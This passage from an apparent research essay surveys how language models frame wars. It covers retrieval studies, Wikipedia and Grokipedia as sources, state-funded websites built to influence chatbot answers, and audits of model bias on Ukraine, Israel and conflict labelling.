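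The researchers varied the languages of the passages and compared the results with answers given without any passages. One of their measures is the gap between languages:

gap = (C − N) ÷ N

C is the percentage of territories that the model assigns to the country in control when asked in that country's language, and N is the equivalent percentage for the other claimants' languages. Without passages, GPT-4o had a C of 77.4% and an N of 67.7%, so the gap was (77.4 − 67.7) ÷ 67.7, or 14.3%. A negative gap would mean that the model favoured the controlling country more when asked in its rivals' languages.

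| Model | No passages | Passages in the question's language | Passages in all relevant languages | English passages only | Passages only in a different language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.3% | 12.4% | 2.4% | 10.9% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.3% | 3.0% | 3.6% | 7.0% | −4.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.4% | 24.5% | 13.0% | 4.6% | −9.0% |
| Command-R | 31.2% | 12.9% | 6.1% | 15.8% | −0.8% |

These numbers come from the paper's full table of results. Its main text gives slightly different ones, with the same broad pattern.

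Passages in all the relevant languages narrowed the gap in all four models. Passages in only the question's language narrowed it much less in GPT-4o and Llama, as we would expect if each language edition leans towards its own side. When the researchers gave a model passages only in a language other than the question's (last column), the gap reversed in three of the four models, because the retrieved passages outweighed the effect of the question's language. The paper attributes one of these reversals to GPT-4o, but its table shows that it was GPT-4o-mini.

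The reversal may have occurred because the Arabic article on Ceuta contains different claims from the Spanish one, or because Arabic text of any kind shifts a model's answers towards Morocco. Testing the same passages translated into both languages would separate these two causes, but the experiment didn't include this test.

Li, Luo and colleagues conclude that retrieval reliably reduces this bias. It did so for the four models above, but not for the smallest ones they tested. The gap for a 7-billion-parameter version of Command-R rose from 3.5% to 45.8% when the model was given passages in the question's language, and was still 40.9% with passages in all relevant languages.

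They also found that retrieval made answers more factual. GPT-4o's English answers matched the reference list for 77% of territories when it had no retrieved passages and for about 81% when it had them. But the reference list comes from an English Wikipedia article, so part of that improvement may just be closer agreement with Wikipedia.

GPT-4o was most consistent across languages when all its passages were in English, giving the same answer 90.1% of the time. A Russian speaker and a Ukrainian speaker would usually get the same answer, but if the English article was slanted, both answers would be too. English speakers may get little benefit from a system that can search other language editions. When GPT-4o answered English questions with all relevant languages available, 93.9% of the retrieved passages were still in English.

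Crimea is the clearest case of a model following Wikipedia. Without retrieved passages, GPT-4o-mini tended to assign the peninsula to Russia. With the passages, which mostly favoured Ukraine, the same model consistently chose Ukraine, so the change came from the passages. Anyone who considers Russia's annexation illegal will see this as a correction, while the Russian government will see it as bias.

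Even a neutral article doesn't guarantee a neutral answer. The same neutral English passage about the Spratly Islands, which six governments claim, came up for questions in every language. When asked in Vietnamese, GPT-4o used it in an answer that called Vietnam's claims well established, and when asked in Chinese, in an answer that stressed China's administration of the islands from Hainan.

Some shifts in the answers had no obvious source in the retrieved passages. Asked in English about disputed islands in the Yalu River, GPT-4o-mini switched its answer from China to North Korea when given passages, although most of them were irrelevant and the relevant ones were neutral. Across the dataset, GPT-4o labeled only 21.5% of the retrieved passages as directly discussing who owned the territory. A changed answer therefore does not always show that the model adopted a passage's view.

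BordIRlines made models choose one owner for each disputed territory, while a chatbot would normally be free to describe the dispute. It also measures something narrower than framing, since it doesn't record what an answer calls a war or whom it quotes first. All the models it tested date from 2024 or earlier. *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) tested the same territories with a method meant to make a model reason through competing arguments, but it also used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Nobody seems to have published results for the much stronger models of 2026, which may handle conflicting passages better.

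### How often chatbots cite Wikipedia

There is no well-established figure for how often chatbots cite Wikipedia when they answer questions about wars. The total number of links also varies widely. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* told the models to cite their sources and found averages from 1.3 links per answer for GPT-4o-mini to 4.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. *Synthetic Sources?* found that ChatGPT averaged about 10 to 20 sources per answer, depending on the topic.

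Wikipedia's share of citations can be much smaller than the share of answers that cite it. If every answer has 20 links and one goes to Wikipedia, Wikipedia receives 5% of the citations but appears in 100% of the answers. We need the second number to estimate how many users encounter its framing. The Wikipedia page may also influence the answer more than the other 19 sources if the answer takes its structure and vocabulary from that page.

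Citations tend to concentrate on certain sites. *Synthetic Sources?* measured this concentration at 0.68 on the Gini index, which is 0 if every site gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single site gets them all. That is consistent with a few sites dominating, but the index doesn't identify them, and the study's questions weren't about wars.

Counting links also misses some uses of Wikipedia. A chatbot may cite another website that has copied a Wikipedia article, or give no link at all. In the news audit, the share of answers with citations ranged from 86% for Hindi to about 94% for the US and Canada, even though the researchers had asked for sources. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. Its researchers had to read the answers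 to work out which sources Claude had used.

### The Wikimedia Foundation's data service

AI companies can use Wikipedia's text for free and without permission, because its licence allows commercial reuse. The Wikimedia Foundation sells them reliable delivery through Wikimedia Enterprise, a service for organisations that use its data in bulk. TechRadar's *Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon are paying up for ‘enterprise’ access to Wikipedia* reports that the Foundation announced several customers on Wikipedia's 25th anniversary in January 2026, including Microsoft, Mistral AI, Perplexity and Pleias, the company behind the SYNTH dataset. Amazon, Google and Meta were already customers. The Foundation didn't disclose what they pay. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed as a customer.

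According to Constellation Research's *Wikimedia Enterprise adds more LLM providers* (2026), the service provides snapshots, single articles on demand and a stream of updates. The snapshots suit training, while the other two suit retrieval. A customer that uses the stream could get a new version of an article almost as soon as an editor saves it. The customer list doesn't show which of these each company uses, or whether its chatbot draws on them when it answers.

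The Foundation's motive is partly financial. *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity* reports that Wikipedia now gets more requests from automated crawlers than from people, and that Jimmy Wales blamed AI crawlers for soaring server costs. The Foundation has asked AI developers to contribute money, use the service instead of crawling the site, and credit Wikipedia for information they take from it. Credit matters for contested framings because a reader who knows a sentence came from Wikipedia can open the article, see its sources and find the argument on its talk page.

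Khattar and Kostakis (2026), in *Mining the commons*, accept that the deals make sense as a way to recover costs but object that a few rich companies are turning volunteers' work into private products. Under the deals, companies get whatever text the editors have agreed on, so a company that dislikes an article's framing still has to persuade the volunteers, filter the article out or use another encyclopedia.

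### Grokipedia

Elon Musk launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, with 885,279 articles written by xAI's model, Grok. Many of them began as Wikipedia articles. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that the articles Grokipedia publishes under a Creative Commons licence are on average 90% similar to their Wikipedia counterparts. If a chatbot cites both encyclopedias for the same sentence about a battle, a reader may think two independent sources agree, even if Grokipedia copied the sentence from Wikipedia.

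Researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Technological University Dublin compared nearly 18,000 of English Wikipedia's most-edited pages with Grokipedia's articles on the same topics. The researchers included Taha Yasseri, who helped devise the measure of controversy based on mutual reverts. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) reports that 66% of the Grokipedia articles were more extensively rewritten. Both encyclopedias drew on left-leaning news sources to a similar degree overall, but Grokipedia cited more right-leaning ones on religion, history, literature and art.

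The Dublin team also found that the rewritten articles relied on fewer references, while *What did Elon change?* found that Grokipedia's articles cited twice as many sources as Wikipedia's. The two findings may be compatible, because the Dublin sample contained only heavily edited pages, which usually have long reference lists on Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* also used English Wikipedia's ratings of sources, among other scores, and found that Grokipedia cited a larger share of unreliable sources. Supporters of Grokipedia would reject Wikipedia's ratings as a standard, since they believe its editors are biased about sources. That objection is weaker for Grokipedia's 42 citations of Stormfront, a neo-Nazi website.

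None of this shows how Grokipedia frames wars. Articles on past wars presumably count as history, but we can't infer from a newspaper's political leaning what it calls a battle in Donetsk. The closest comparison is *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026), which covers geopolitics, US politics and conspiracy theories. It mapped the actors in each article and the relations between them, and found these largely the same in both encyclopedias. The main difference was that Grokipedia's evaluative language was more moralised and more focused on conflict. The two encyclopedias can therefore largely agree on who did what and still frame it differently.

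Grokipedia also handles objections differently from Wikipedia. Readers can request changes, which Grok reviews, and *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) notes that the review process has changed repeatedly. On Wikipedia, a small group of volunteers can dominate an article, but outsiders can read their arguments and identify their edits. Saeedeh Mohammadi, lead author on the Dublin study, argues that bias in AI-generated encyclopedias is often less visible because they operate largely out of view.

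### Websites aimed at chatbots

Governments and their contractors can also try to reach chatbots without going through an encyclopedia's editors. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Its pages have also turned up in web data that developers use to train models. But DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) notes that retrieval is easier to protect than training data, since a company can block a website when the chatbot answers.

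Researchers disagree about how well the network works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones, and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In its own test in April 2025, four chatbots gave 416 answers to 13 prompts. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly without endorsing them.

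Nearly all the references to Pravda sites came in response to very specific questions that reputable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers blame "data voids", topics with little reliable information, more than deliberate manipulation. Riddle, a publication on Russian affairs, argues that the two sets of findings are compatible because propaganda works best where little else is available. The two explanations also overlap, since a propagandist can create a data void by inventing an event that no newspaper will cover.

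The Global Disinformation Index tested this weakness in 2026 with questions chosen from data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers on contested or false claims. About 70% of the answers repeated the claim, though some then challenged it. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, or about a third of all its answers. Claude did so in 28%, or about a fifth of all its answers. These rates are much higher than the 5% in the earlier test, but every question was of the kind most likely to produce such answers, so they don't show how often ordinary users get them.

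One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to the Index, it had not. Claude attributed the claim of a capture to Russia's defence ministry and warned that it had found no independent confirmation. It also quoted the ministry's statement that Russian troops had "liberated" the village. Mistral, asked the same question eight times, gave answers that ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact.

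A broader test found a lower rate. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a sanctioned Russian organisation. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, while 52% directly refuted them.

Israel's government has openly paid for similar work. Since 2025 it has employed Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale. According to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*, the contract calls for websites and content to influence how chatbots frame their answers, and the firm has set up at least 11 sites. Each discloses that the firm runs it for Israel. Parscale says the sites correct false claims and that making accurate information available to AI systems is ethical. Craig Holman of Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group,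 considers the campaign far outside normal lobbying.

Reports of the campaign's success conflict. Parscale's team told Axios that chatbots were using information from the sites, but gave no data (*Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign*, 2026). When Axios searched ChatGPT using language from one of the sites, the answer cited none of them. The Washington Examiner couldn't get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite them either. In July, Drop Site News reported in *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) that the campaign was working, based on its analysis of chatbot answers and training data. Disinformation experts had reviewed the analysis. The campaign may have become more effective between these tests, or the reporters may have asked different questions.

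The Hanover Institute, a separate Israeli-funded site, published 124 unsigned papers in nine days in August 2026, according to *Israel's flailing chatbot army* (Porath, 2026) in +972, a magazine highly critical of Israel's government. For *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, 404 Media ran three of the papers through a detection tool, which classified everything except the bibliographies as AI-written. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, reports that Politico found ChatGPT and Perplexity citing the site in answers about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism.

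Politico found that chatbots retrieved the site, but this doesn't show that their answers would have been different without it. The Global Disinformation Index tested this on a small scale for Russian-aligned sites by blocking 191 of them from Claude's searches. Such sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the Russian claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other.

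## Audits of model answers about wars

In an output audit, the auditor asks a model questions that differ in one respect, such as the language or the name of a country, and compares the answers. The audit does not involve the model's training data or retrieved pages, so anyone with access to a model can do one, even on commercial systems whose training data is secret. Audits measure only what a model answers, so explaining why it gives those answers requires other evidence.

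### How an audit works

To test whether a model judges Russia and Ukraine by the same standard, an auditor could write pairs of statements, one from each side's position, and record how far the model agrees with each. They could also describe an invented attack twice, swapping the two countries' names, or ask the same question in Russian and Ukrainian. Asking who is responsible for the war wouldn't settle this, because a fair answer could still blame one side.

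Each design has its own errors. Paired statements are rarely equally strong, so a model may favor one side's statement because it is easier to defend. Exchanging names can produce an implausible story, and the model's answer may change for that reason rather than because of the country. Comparisons between languages depend on the translation, since rendering "occupation" as "control", for example, changes the meaning of the question.

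Auditors also need to repeat their questions or measure random variation in some other way, because a model usually chooses its words partly at random. Even a model set to always choose the most probable word may answer differently after a trivial change to the question.

Answers are easiest to score when they are numbers, such as a death toll or a level of agreement, because a program can extract them by a fixed rule. Numeric scoring misses most framing, which is in the wording of ordinary prose. People can judge prose, but they work slowly and bring their own views of the conflict. Another language model can judge thousands of answers, but it may share the slant that the audit is meant to detect.

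An audit's results also depend on its questions. *BIPOLAR* (Filip, Pavlíček and Sosík, 2025) tested several models on artificial statements about the Russia-Ukraine war, balanced between the two sides. This balance partly avoids the weakness of sentiment scores for accounts of real atrocities. But a model that treats the invented statements evenly may still describe the actual war in one side's terms.

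### Ukraine in 112 languages

The broadest audit of answers about Ukraine is by Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*. In September 2026 he gave 20 statements to GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 112 languages, ten times each. That produced 3 × 20 × 112 × 10 = 67,200 scores. The statements form ten pairs. In one, the pro-Russian statement gives NATO's expansion substantial responsibility for the war, and the pro-Ukrainian one gives it to Russia's expansionist foreign policy. For each language, he calculated:

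balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements

The balance can range from −100 to 100, and a negative value means more agreement with Ukraine's side. Suppose a model gives the NATO statement 30 out of 100 and the statement about Russia's foreign policy 90. On another pair, it gives 5 to the claim that Russia was justified in using force to keep Ukraine out of NATO, and 85 to the claim that Ukraine was justified in seeking membership. The average is 17.5 for Russia's side and 87.5 for Ukraine's, so the balance is −70.

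The balance was negative in every language, but its size varied a great deal:

| Language | Balance, average of three models |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

Ukrainian accounts for nearly all of the 25.5-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian. Chupilkin also averaged the balance of each country's official languages, and the mean across 197 countries and territories was −47.9. Ukrainian is almost 23 points from that mean, and Russian is only three. If Russian state media dominated what models learn in Russian, we would expect Russian to stand out, yet Mandarin leans slightly less towards Ukraine than Russian does. Russian-language training text also includes independent journalism, writing by Ukrainians and Russian Wikipedia, which may offset the state's account.

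The country scores follow political divisions. They correlate at 0.57 with the share of people who view Russia favourably in 35 countries, and at 0.38 with failure to support Ukraine in six United Nations votes. Among 41 donor countries, the correlation with aid to Ukraine relative to the size of the economy is −0.71, so countries that give a larger share tend to have languages in which the models favour Ukraine more. Many countries share English, French or Spanish and therefore part of their score, but all three correlations became slightly stronger when Chupilkin merged countries with identical sets of languages.

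Part of this pattern may reflect how well the models handle each language. A model that handles Sango poorly might score both statements in a pair near the middle, which would move the balance towards zero and look like a shift towards Russia. The big donors are mostly European countries whose languages have plenty of training text, so this could contribute to the correlation with aid. It can't explain the results in Mandarin, which also has plenty of training text. Testing the models on control statements with undisputed answers in all 112 languages would show how large the effect is.

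Chupilkin used automatic translation and checks, and he acknowledges that these don't prove the statements mean the same in every language. He suggests that each side's wartime messages may have entered the training data, citing experiments by Waight and colleagues on Chinese state media, but he did not trace any message through that data.

A negative balance isn't by itself evidence of bias. The paired statements about NATO compare using military force with applying to join an alliance, and most international lawyers would treat those very differently. The differences between languages are more informative, because the same models were supposedly answering the same questions.

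The audit also measures models' opinions about the war more than their framing of it. The pro-Russian statement about Russia's motives begins with "Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine", words the Kremlin rejects. A model could therefore agree with the statement without adopting Russia's name for the war. The audit did not record what the models would call the war unprompted.

### Same facts, different words

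In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) studied wording directly by asking ChatGPT 5.2, in Russian and in Ukrainian, to analyse a document from May 2019. In the document, Ukrainian campaign groups, think tanks and activists set "red lines" for the newly inaugurated president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Both analyses correctly gave the date, the kinds of signatories, and Zelensky's 73% share of the vote.

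In Russian, ChatGPT called the signatories a "quasi-elite" and the document a "manifesto of limited sovereignty". In Ukrainian, it called them a "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" and the document a "political declaration of conditions of loyalty". The Russian answer used the term "ideological supervision" where the Ukrainian one used "normative restraint from below". The two answers agree on the facts and differ in framing, so a check of factual accuracy would have passed both.

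However, Smirnov ran only one conversation in each language, so some of the contrast could be chance. He thinks the most likely cause is that Russian and Ukrainian sources write about these groups differently. He also considers two other explanations: the people who rated answers in post-training may have held different views in each language, or the model may have adapted its answers to inferred reader expectations. A later version of the study added Anthropic's Claude Opus. According to PulseAugur's *LLM analysis of political documents shifts with prompt language*, the effect was similar in direction across models but varied in strength.

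Other audits show how much answers depend on the model. For *What does AI think about Ukraine?*, the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua and the research organisation OpenBabylon asked 27 open models 2,803 questions in English, each with four possible answers ranging from pro-Ukrainian to pro-Russian. Scroll.media's *27 AI Models Tested on Ukraine* reports that the most pro-Russian model chose disinformation in nearly a third of its responses, while others clearly identified Russia as the aggressor. The language of the questions can't explain these differences, since every question was in English.

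Alice, the assistant of the Russian technology company Yandex, blamed Ukraine and the West when Ihor Samokhodskyi, founder of Policy Genome, asked it in Russian who had started the war. It also said that the Bucha massacre, in which Russian troops killed civilians in 2022, was staged. The three models in Chupilkin's audit still leaned towards Ukraine when questioned in Russian. A company's policy, or the law it operates under, can evidently change answers far more than the language of the question does.

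Adapting a model to a country's language doesn't necessarily give it that country's position. Klynina's *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested Lapa, an open model fine-tuned for Ukrainian. On ten expert-style questions, Lapa supported the Ukrainian position less than the average of the models tested, by about 10 points per question in English, 12 in Ukrainian and 18 in Russian. A model adapted for Russian supported it more than average. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if the politics of an answer simply followed the language of the training text.

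In *Propaganda Signals in LLMs*, Shabat, Guy and Radinsky (2026) paired neutral statements about events in the Russia–Ukraine war with Russian- and Ukrainian-oriented accounts from news outlets and the messaging service Telegram. They asked models questions only in English and measured which account each answer was closer to in meaning. Each model's leaning was stable across different prompts, and standard tests of factual accuracy did not detect it. The researchers also classified the techniques in the answers, including the choice of place names.

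Closeness in meaning is an imperfect sign of agreement. If the Ukrainian account of a missile strike describes the victims and the Russian one describes the target, an answer that mentions the victims will probably be closer to the Ukrainian account, even if it takes no position on the strike. The separate count of place names is easier to interpret because "Kyiv" and "Kiev" refer to the same city.

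A model whose opinions favour one side can also write sentences that favour the other. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) counted grammatical patterns in four models' writing about the war in Ukraine. Russia came first in 79% to 86% of cases and was the subject more often than Ukraine. Sentences of the form "Despite Ukrainian resistance, Russia continues to advance" appeared 30 times, while the reverse, in which Ukraine holds despite Russian challenges, appeared six times. The more common form presents Russia's advance as the main event and Ukraine's defence as an obstacle.

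But the army on the offensive will be the subject of more sentences, and sentences about its advances may be accurate. The models also wrote 224 times that Russia "claims" something, a verb that signals doubt. An auditor who counted only sentence subjects would see a lean towards Russia, while one who counted only verbs might see a lean towards Ukraine.

### Death tolls in Hebrew and Arabic

*How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT* (Steinert and Kazenwadel, 2024) is the most careful comparison of languages for the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and one of the oldest. The researchers took Israeli airstrikes from a database of conflict events and repeatedly asked GPT-3.5 in Hebrew and Arabic how many people each strike had killed. They did the same for Turkish airstrikes in Turkish and Kurdish. Because the answers were numbers, the researchers didn't have to judge tone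 across languages.

Estimates of the toll were on average 34% (± 11 percentage points) lower in the attacker's language. If the average toll were 50 in the Arabic answers, it would be about 33 in the Hebrew ones. In the attacker's language, the model was also more likely to deny that the attack had happened, or to describe an attack by the other side instead. A shorter test with GPT-4 showed the same trends.

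The University of Zurich, where Steinert worked, warned that such answers could lead people in Israel to believe that airstrikes on Gaza cause fewer casualties than Arabic speakers think. The concern is reasonable, but the Hebrew figures were not necessarily too low. The researchers found that the model's tolls in both languages were significantly higher than those in Arabic news reports from the days after each strike. Among answers that gave a number, the Hebrew figures were therefore closer to the Arabic press reports than the Arabic figures were.

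Steinert and Kazenwadel attribute this to both media coverage and model error. News in the targeted group's language reports more of its deaths, and the model often fails to match an airstrike with its death toll. It may instead give the number from a more famous attack or a running total for the whole war. Such numbers are more common in Arabic text, so the same mistake produces a larger figure in Arabic. These errors bias the answers in a clear direction even if no source published a false toll.

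The questions in this audit are close to the ordinary factual questions needed to test the fourth premise. However, it used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are very old by the standards of late 2026, and newer models may be much better at matching events with numbers.

### The ADL's test of chatbots

In March 2025 the ADL released *Generating Hate*, which tested GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The ADL worked on it with Builders for Tomorrow, its partner on the study of Wikipedia editors published the same month. According to Jewish Insider's *Leading AI tools demonstrate ‘concerning’ bias against Israel and Jews* (2025), the ADL asked the models to evaluate statements 8,600 times.

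ADL's press release *Anti-Jewish and Anti-Israel Bias Found in Leading AI Models* (2025) described patterns of bias, misinformation and "selective engagement" in all four models. Llama did worst overall. The Jewish Virtual Library's summary, *ADL Report* (2025), adds that GPT and Claude were particularly biased against Israel, and that GPT scored lowest on questions about the Israel-Hamas war.

Meta and Google objected that people usually ask chatbots open questions rather than making them choose from fixed responses. Google also said that the ADL had tested a version of Gemini for developers, not the consumer app. These are fair objections to using the scores as a measure of what ordinary users read, but they don't show that the models were unbiased. A company that runs its own open-ended tests could publish the results.

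Deciding which answers count as biased is harder. A model that even partly agrees with a conspiracy theory about Jews has clearly failed, but reliable sources disagree on many claims about the war. A model might lose marks for following the majority of genocide scholars if the auditor rejects their conclusion, or for following the Israeli government if the auditor is pro-Palestinian. The ADL is a party to this dispute, so its results on Israel, much more than its results on conspiracy theories, need checking against a standard that both sides could accept in advance.

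A later audit covering this war examined the sources chatbots cited rather than the opinions they expressed. In October and November 2025, researchers at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on three conflicts, including the one between Israel and Hamas. FDD (2026) treats the models' citations of propaganda as a threat to national security. A citation shows which source a chatbot directed its user to, but the answer may have quoted that source only to dispute it.

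### Exchanging the countries

Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, provide a standard that doesn't depend on who is right about a real war. They wrote 61 scenarios of possible crimes under international law. In one, a country's armed forces drop a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building in the invented town of Eastville in 2028, killing 106 civilians. They gave the model this scenario with Russia as the attacker and Ukraine as the target, and then with the countries swapped. A consistent model should analyse both versions the same way.

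One audit tested seven open models on 5,600 pairs of prompts in English. The tasks were to classify the act under law, rate its severity, defend the attacker and argue for the target. Claude Opus 4.5 compared each pair of answers and scored their inconsistency from 0 to 3 on each of framing, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame, for a maximum of 15.

All seven models were less consistent about countries in conflict or political tension than about fictional countries and peaceful pairs such as France and Germany. But much of the measured inconsistency was unrelated to the countries. When the researchers reworded only the opening line of the prompt, the average inconsistency score was 2.54 out of 15. When they exchanged the countries' names in the same scenarios, it was 3.78, or 1.24 points higher. Exchanging the names added 0.57 points for the fictional and peaceful pairs,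 so the effect specific to countries in dispute is about 0.7 points.

That average effect was small but consistent, and it was more visible in some parts of the answers than in others. The difference in framing roughly doubled, from 0.30 points with the reworded opening to 0.62 with the countries exchanged. Differences in the depth of argument were larger, but they were almost as large when nothing important had changed.

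Some inconsistency arose because models treated only one version as realistic, correctly or not. In 22% of the pairs involving conflict or tension, the Chinese model Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario as false or disputed a country's status in only one of the two versions. Excluding all pairs with such rejections lowered its average score from 4.96 to 3.27. The researchers note that correcting an implausible story may be accurate from the model's perspective. However, the user who asked about that version still gets a correction instead of an analysis.

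They also worked out which country came off better in each pair of answers. To check whether the judge was reacting to the names, they repeated the scoring on a smaller sample with the countries hidden from it:

| Countries | First favoured | Second favoured | Neither | First country's share, names visible | First country's share, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia–Ukraine | 28 | 176 | 48 | 18% | 28% |
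| Iran–Israel | 22 | 171 | 66 | 13% | 36% |
| Israel–Palestine | 102 | 75 | 82 | 69% | 36% |
| Armenia–Azerbaijan | 112 | 59 | 102 | 63% | 44% |

The shares in the last two columns leave out pairs that favoured neither country, and each is based on only about 30 pairs. Ukraine's advantage over Russia mostly remained when the judge couldn't see the names, but Israel's advantage over Palestine did not. Israel's advantage also reversed when the researchers asked the judge only which country was favoured. They therefore describe the direction for Israel and Palestine as not robust. Hiding the names may have removed the judge's own bias or knowledge that the judge needed, and the experiment can't show which.

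Two people scored 50 pairs without seeing the scores from Claude, the judging model. They agreed well with each other but less well with Claude, though half of the pairs were those on which Claude and a second judging model had disagreed most. On the other half, which was chosen at random, Claude's scores were much closer to theirs. Claude's scores are therefore more dependable for comparing groups of answers than for judging a single pair.

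Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, wrote opposing national views of 109 real historical events and asked four models which view was correct. On disputes between the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American view 81% of the time. When the researchers swapped the country labels, it chose the view labelled American 26% of the time, the one labelled Chinese 31%, and called both wrong 43% of the time. Many of the mislabelled views would have made no sense, such as China defending American sanctions against itself, so the model may have rejected both views more often because the labels did not fit.

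The Russian model GigaChat-Max also chose the American view over the Chinese one in 71% of cases, but in only 14% once the prompt named the country behind each view. Adding these labels therefore changed the apparent bias by more than most of the differences between models. The researchers took most of their background material from Wikipedia and acknowledge that it may be biased. If a supposedly neutral description already favours one side, a model that agrees with that side may just be reading the description correctly.

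### Battles and attacks on civilians

A framing can also affect how a model classifies an event for a conflict database. Aid agencies and researchers use databases that separate battles between armed groups from violence against civilians. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) gave models short descriptions of events in Nigeria and Cameroon and compared the models' labels with those of ACLED, a project whose staff classify such events by hand.

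Google's small Gemma 3 4B labelled 62 of 339 battles in Cameroon (18%) as violence against civilians, but labelled none of 362 attacks on civilians as battles. A small Llama model made the same error in 10% of battles. The distinction matters to readers because an attack on civilians is usually a crime and a battle may not be.

Muki and Owolabi then added loaded phrases to the descriptions while leaving the reported actions unchanged. In Nigeria, phrases such as "unprovoked" and "using excessive force" changed the label in 34% of cases for OLMo 2 and 26% for Mistral. Their highest figure, 67% for "violating human rights" in Cameroon, comes from just six cases. Such phrases hardly changed the labels given by two models that they had trained on ACLED's own data. The labels given by general models of this size evidently depend partly on the source's wording, so a loaded description in a retrieved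 article could affect an answer even if the model had no leaning of its own.

They also report that models favour governments. In Nigeria, Llama labelled events as violence against civilians 36 percentage points less often when they involved state forces than when they involved other groups. Much of that gap probably reflects a real difference between the events, because one of the models trained on ACLED data had a gap of 31 points while labelling 97% of the 1,000 Nigerian events correctly. Each group had 500 events, so that model's 28 errors could account for at most about 6 points of its gap, and at least 25 points must come from ACLED's labels. Missed attacks are better evidence of bias. Mistral was 22.5 percentage points less likely to recognise an actual attack on civilians when state forces had carried it out.

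These are small models from 2024 and 2025, and much larger ones may do better. The researchers chose them because they cost less to run, and an organisation with little money might use them for the same reason.

### Whether the models lean the way Wikipedia does

The audits show that models' answers about wars vary with the language of the question and the names of the countries, and that models differ greatly from one another. For Ukraine, it is mostly clear which side the models favour. The three commercial models Chupilkin tested and the seven open models in *Poli-Bias* favoured Ukraine. English Wikipedia does too, if we count its use of "invasion" and its exclusion of Russian state outlets. But most of the Western press and most governments that voted at the United Nations also took Ukraine's side, so a model trained without Wikipedia would probably lean the same way.

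The audits disagree about Israel and the Palestinians. Wikipedia's critics say it is biased against Israel, and the ADL found the same bias in chatbots. *Poli-Bias* found a slight advantage for Israel that disappeared under a different test. Both results could be right, because the ADL asked for judgements about real controversies, while *Poli-Bias* used fictional attacks set in 2028. A model might repeat Wikipedia's account of the war in Gaza and still judge an imaginary bombing evenly. The direction of the models' bias therefore neither confirms nor rules out that they inherited it from Wikipedia.

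Differences between languages look more promising as evidence because Wikipedia's language editions also differ, but they could have other causes. The lower death tolls that models give in Hebrew than in Arabic could arise if each edition favoured its own side, or from the news in each language. Steinert and Kazenwadel also found signs of a model error that does not depend on bias in any single source. Editors of Russian Wikipedia kept the word "invasion", so answers in Russian that favour Ukraine would fit that edition, but they would fit equally well with post-training done mainly in English whose effects carried over to Russian.

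Other findings are hard to attribute to Wikipedia. Alice and Chupilkin's models gave opposite answers in the same language, although their developers could all have used the same free encyclopedia. Lapa's lean away from Ukraine's position suggests that its fine-tuning or base model is the cause. The one-sided corrections in *Poli-Bias* partly reflect what has happened between two countries, and some of the gap between Nigerian soldiers and armed groups came from the events themselves.

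None of these audits changed the amount of Wikipedia text in a model's training data or compared models that differed only in that amount. None focused on cases where Wikipedia's wording differs from that of the news reports it cites. The audits also mostly asked models for opinions, ratings or numbers, whereas a dispute over a Wikipedia title affects what an event is called. The closest they come to measuring which names models use is the count of place names by Shabat and colleagues.

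## Tracing answers back to Wikipedia edits

Researchers need to change or search a model's training text to find out whether it learned one side's wording from Wikipedia. Only one team seems to have tried this with real Wikipedia edits, and those edits were about animal welfare, not war.

In *Small edits, large models* (2026), Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck studied the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose coalition of volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to articles on subjects such as restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. The group had made 125 edits to 115 articles. The researchers say the edits followed Wikipedia's policies but deliberately gave animal welfare more prominence. This is framing by emphasis, so the study is also relevant to articles about wars.

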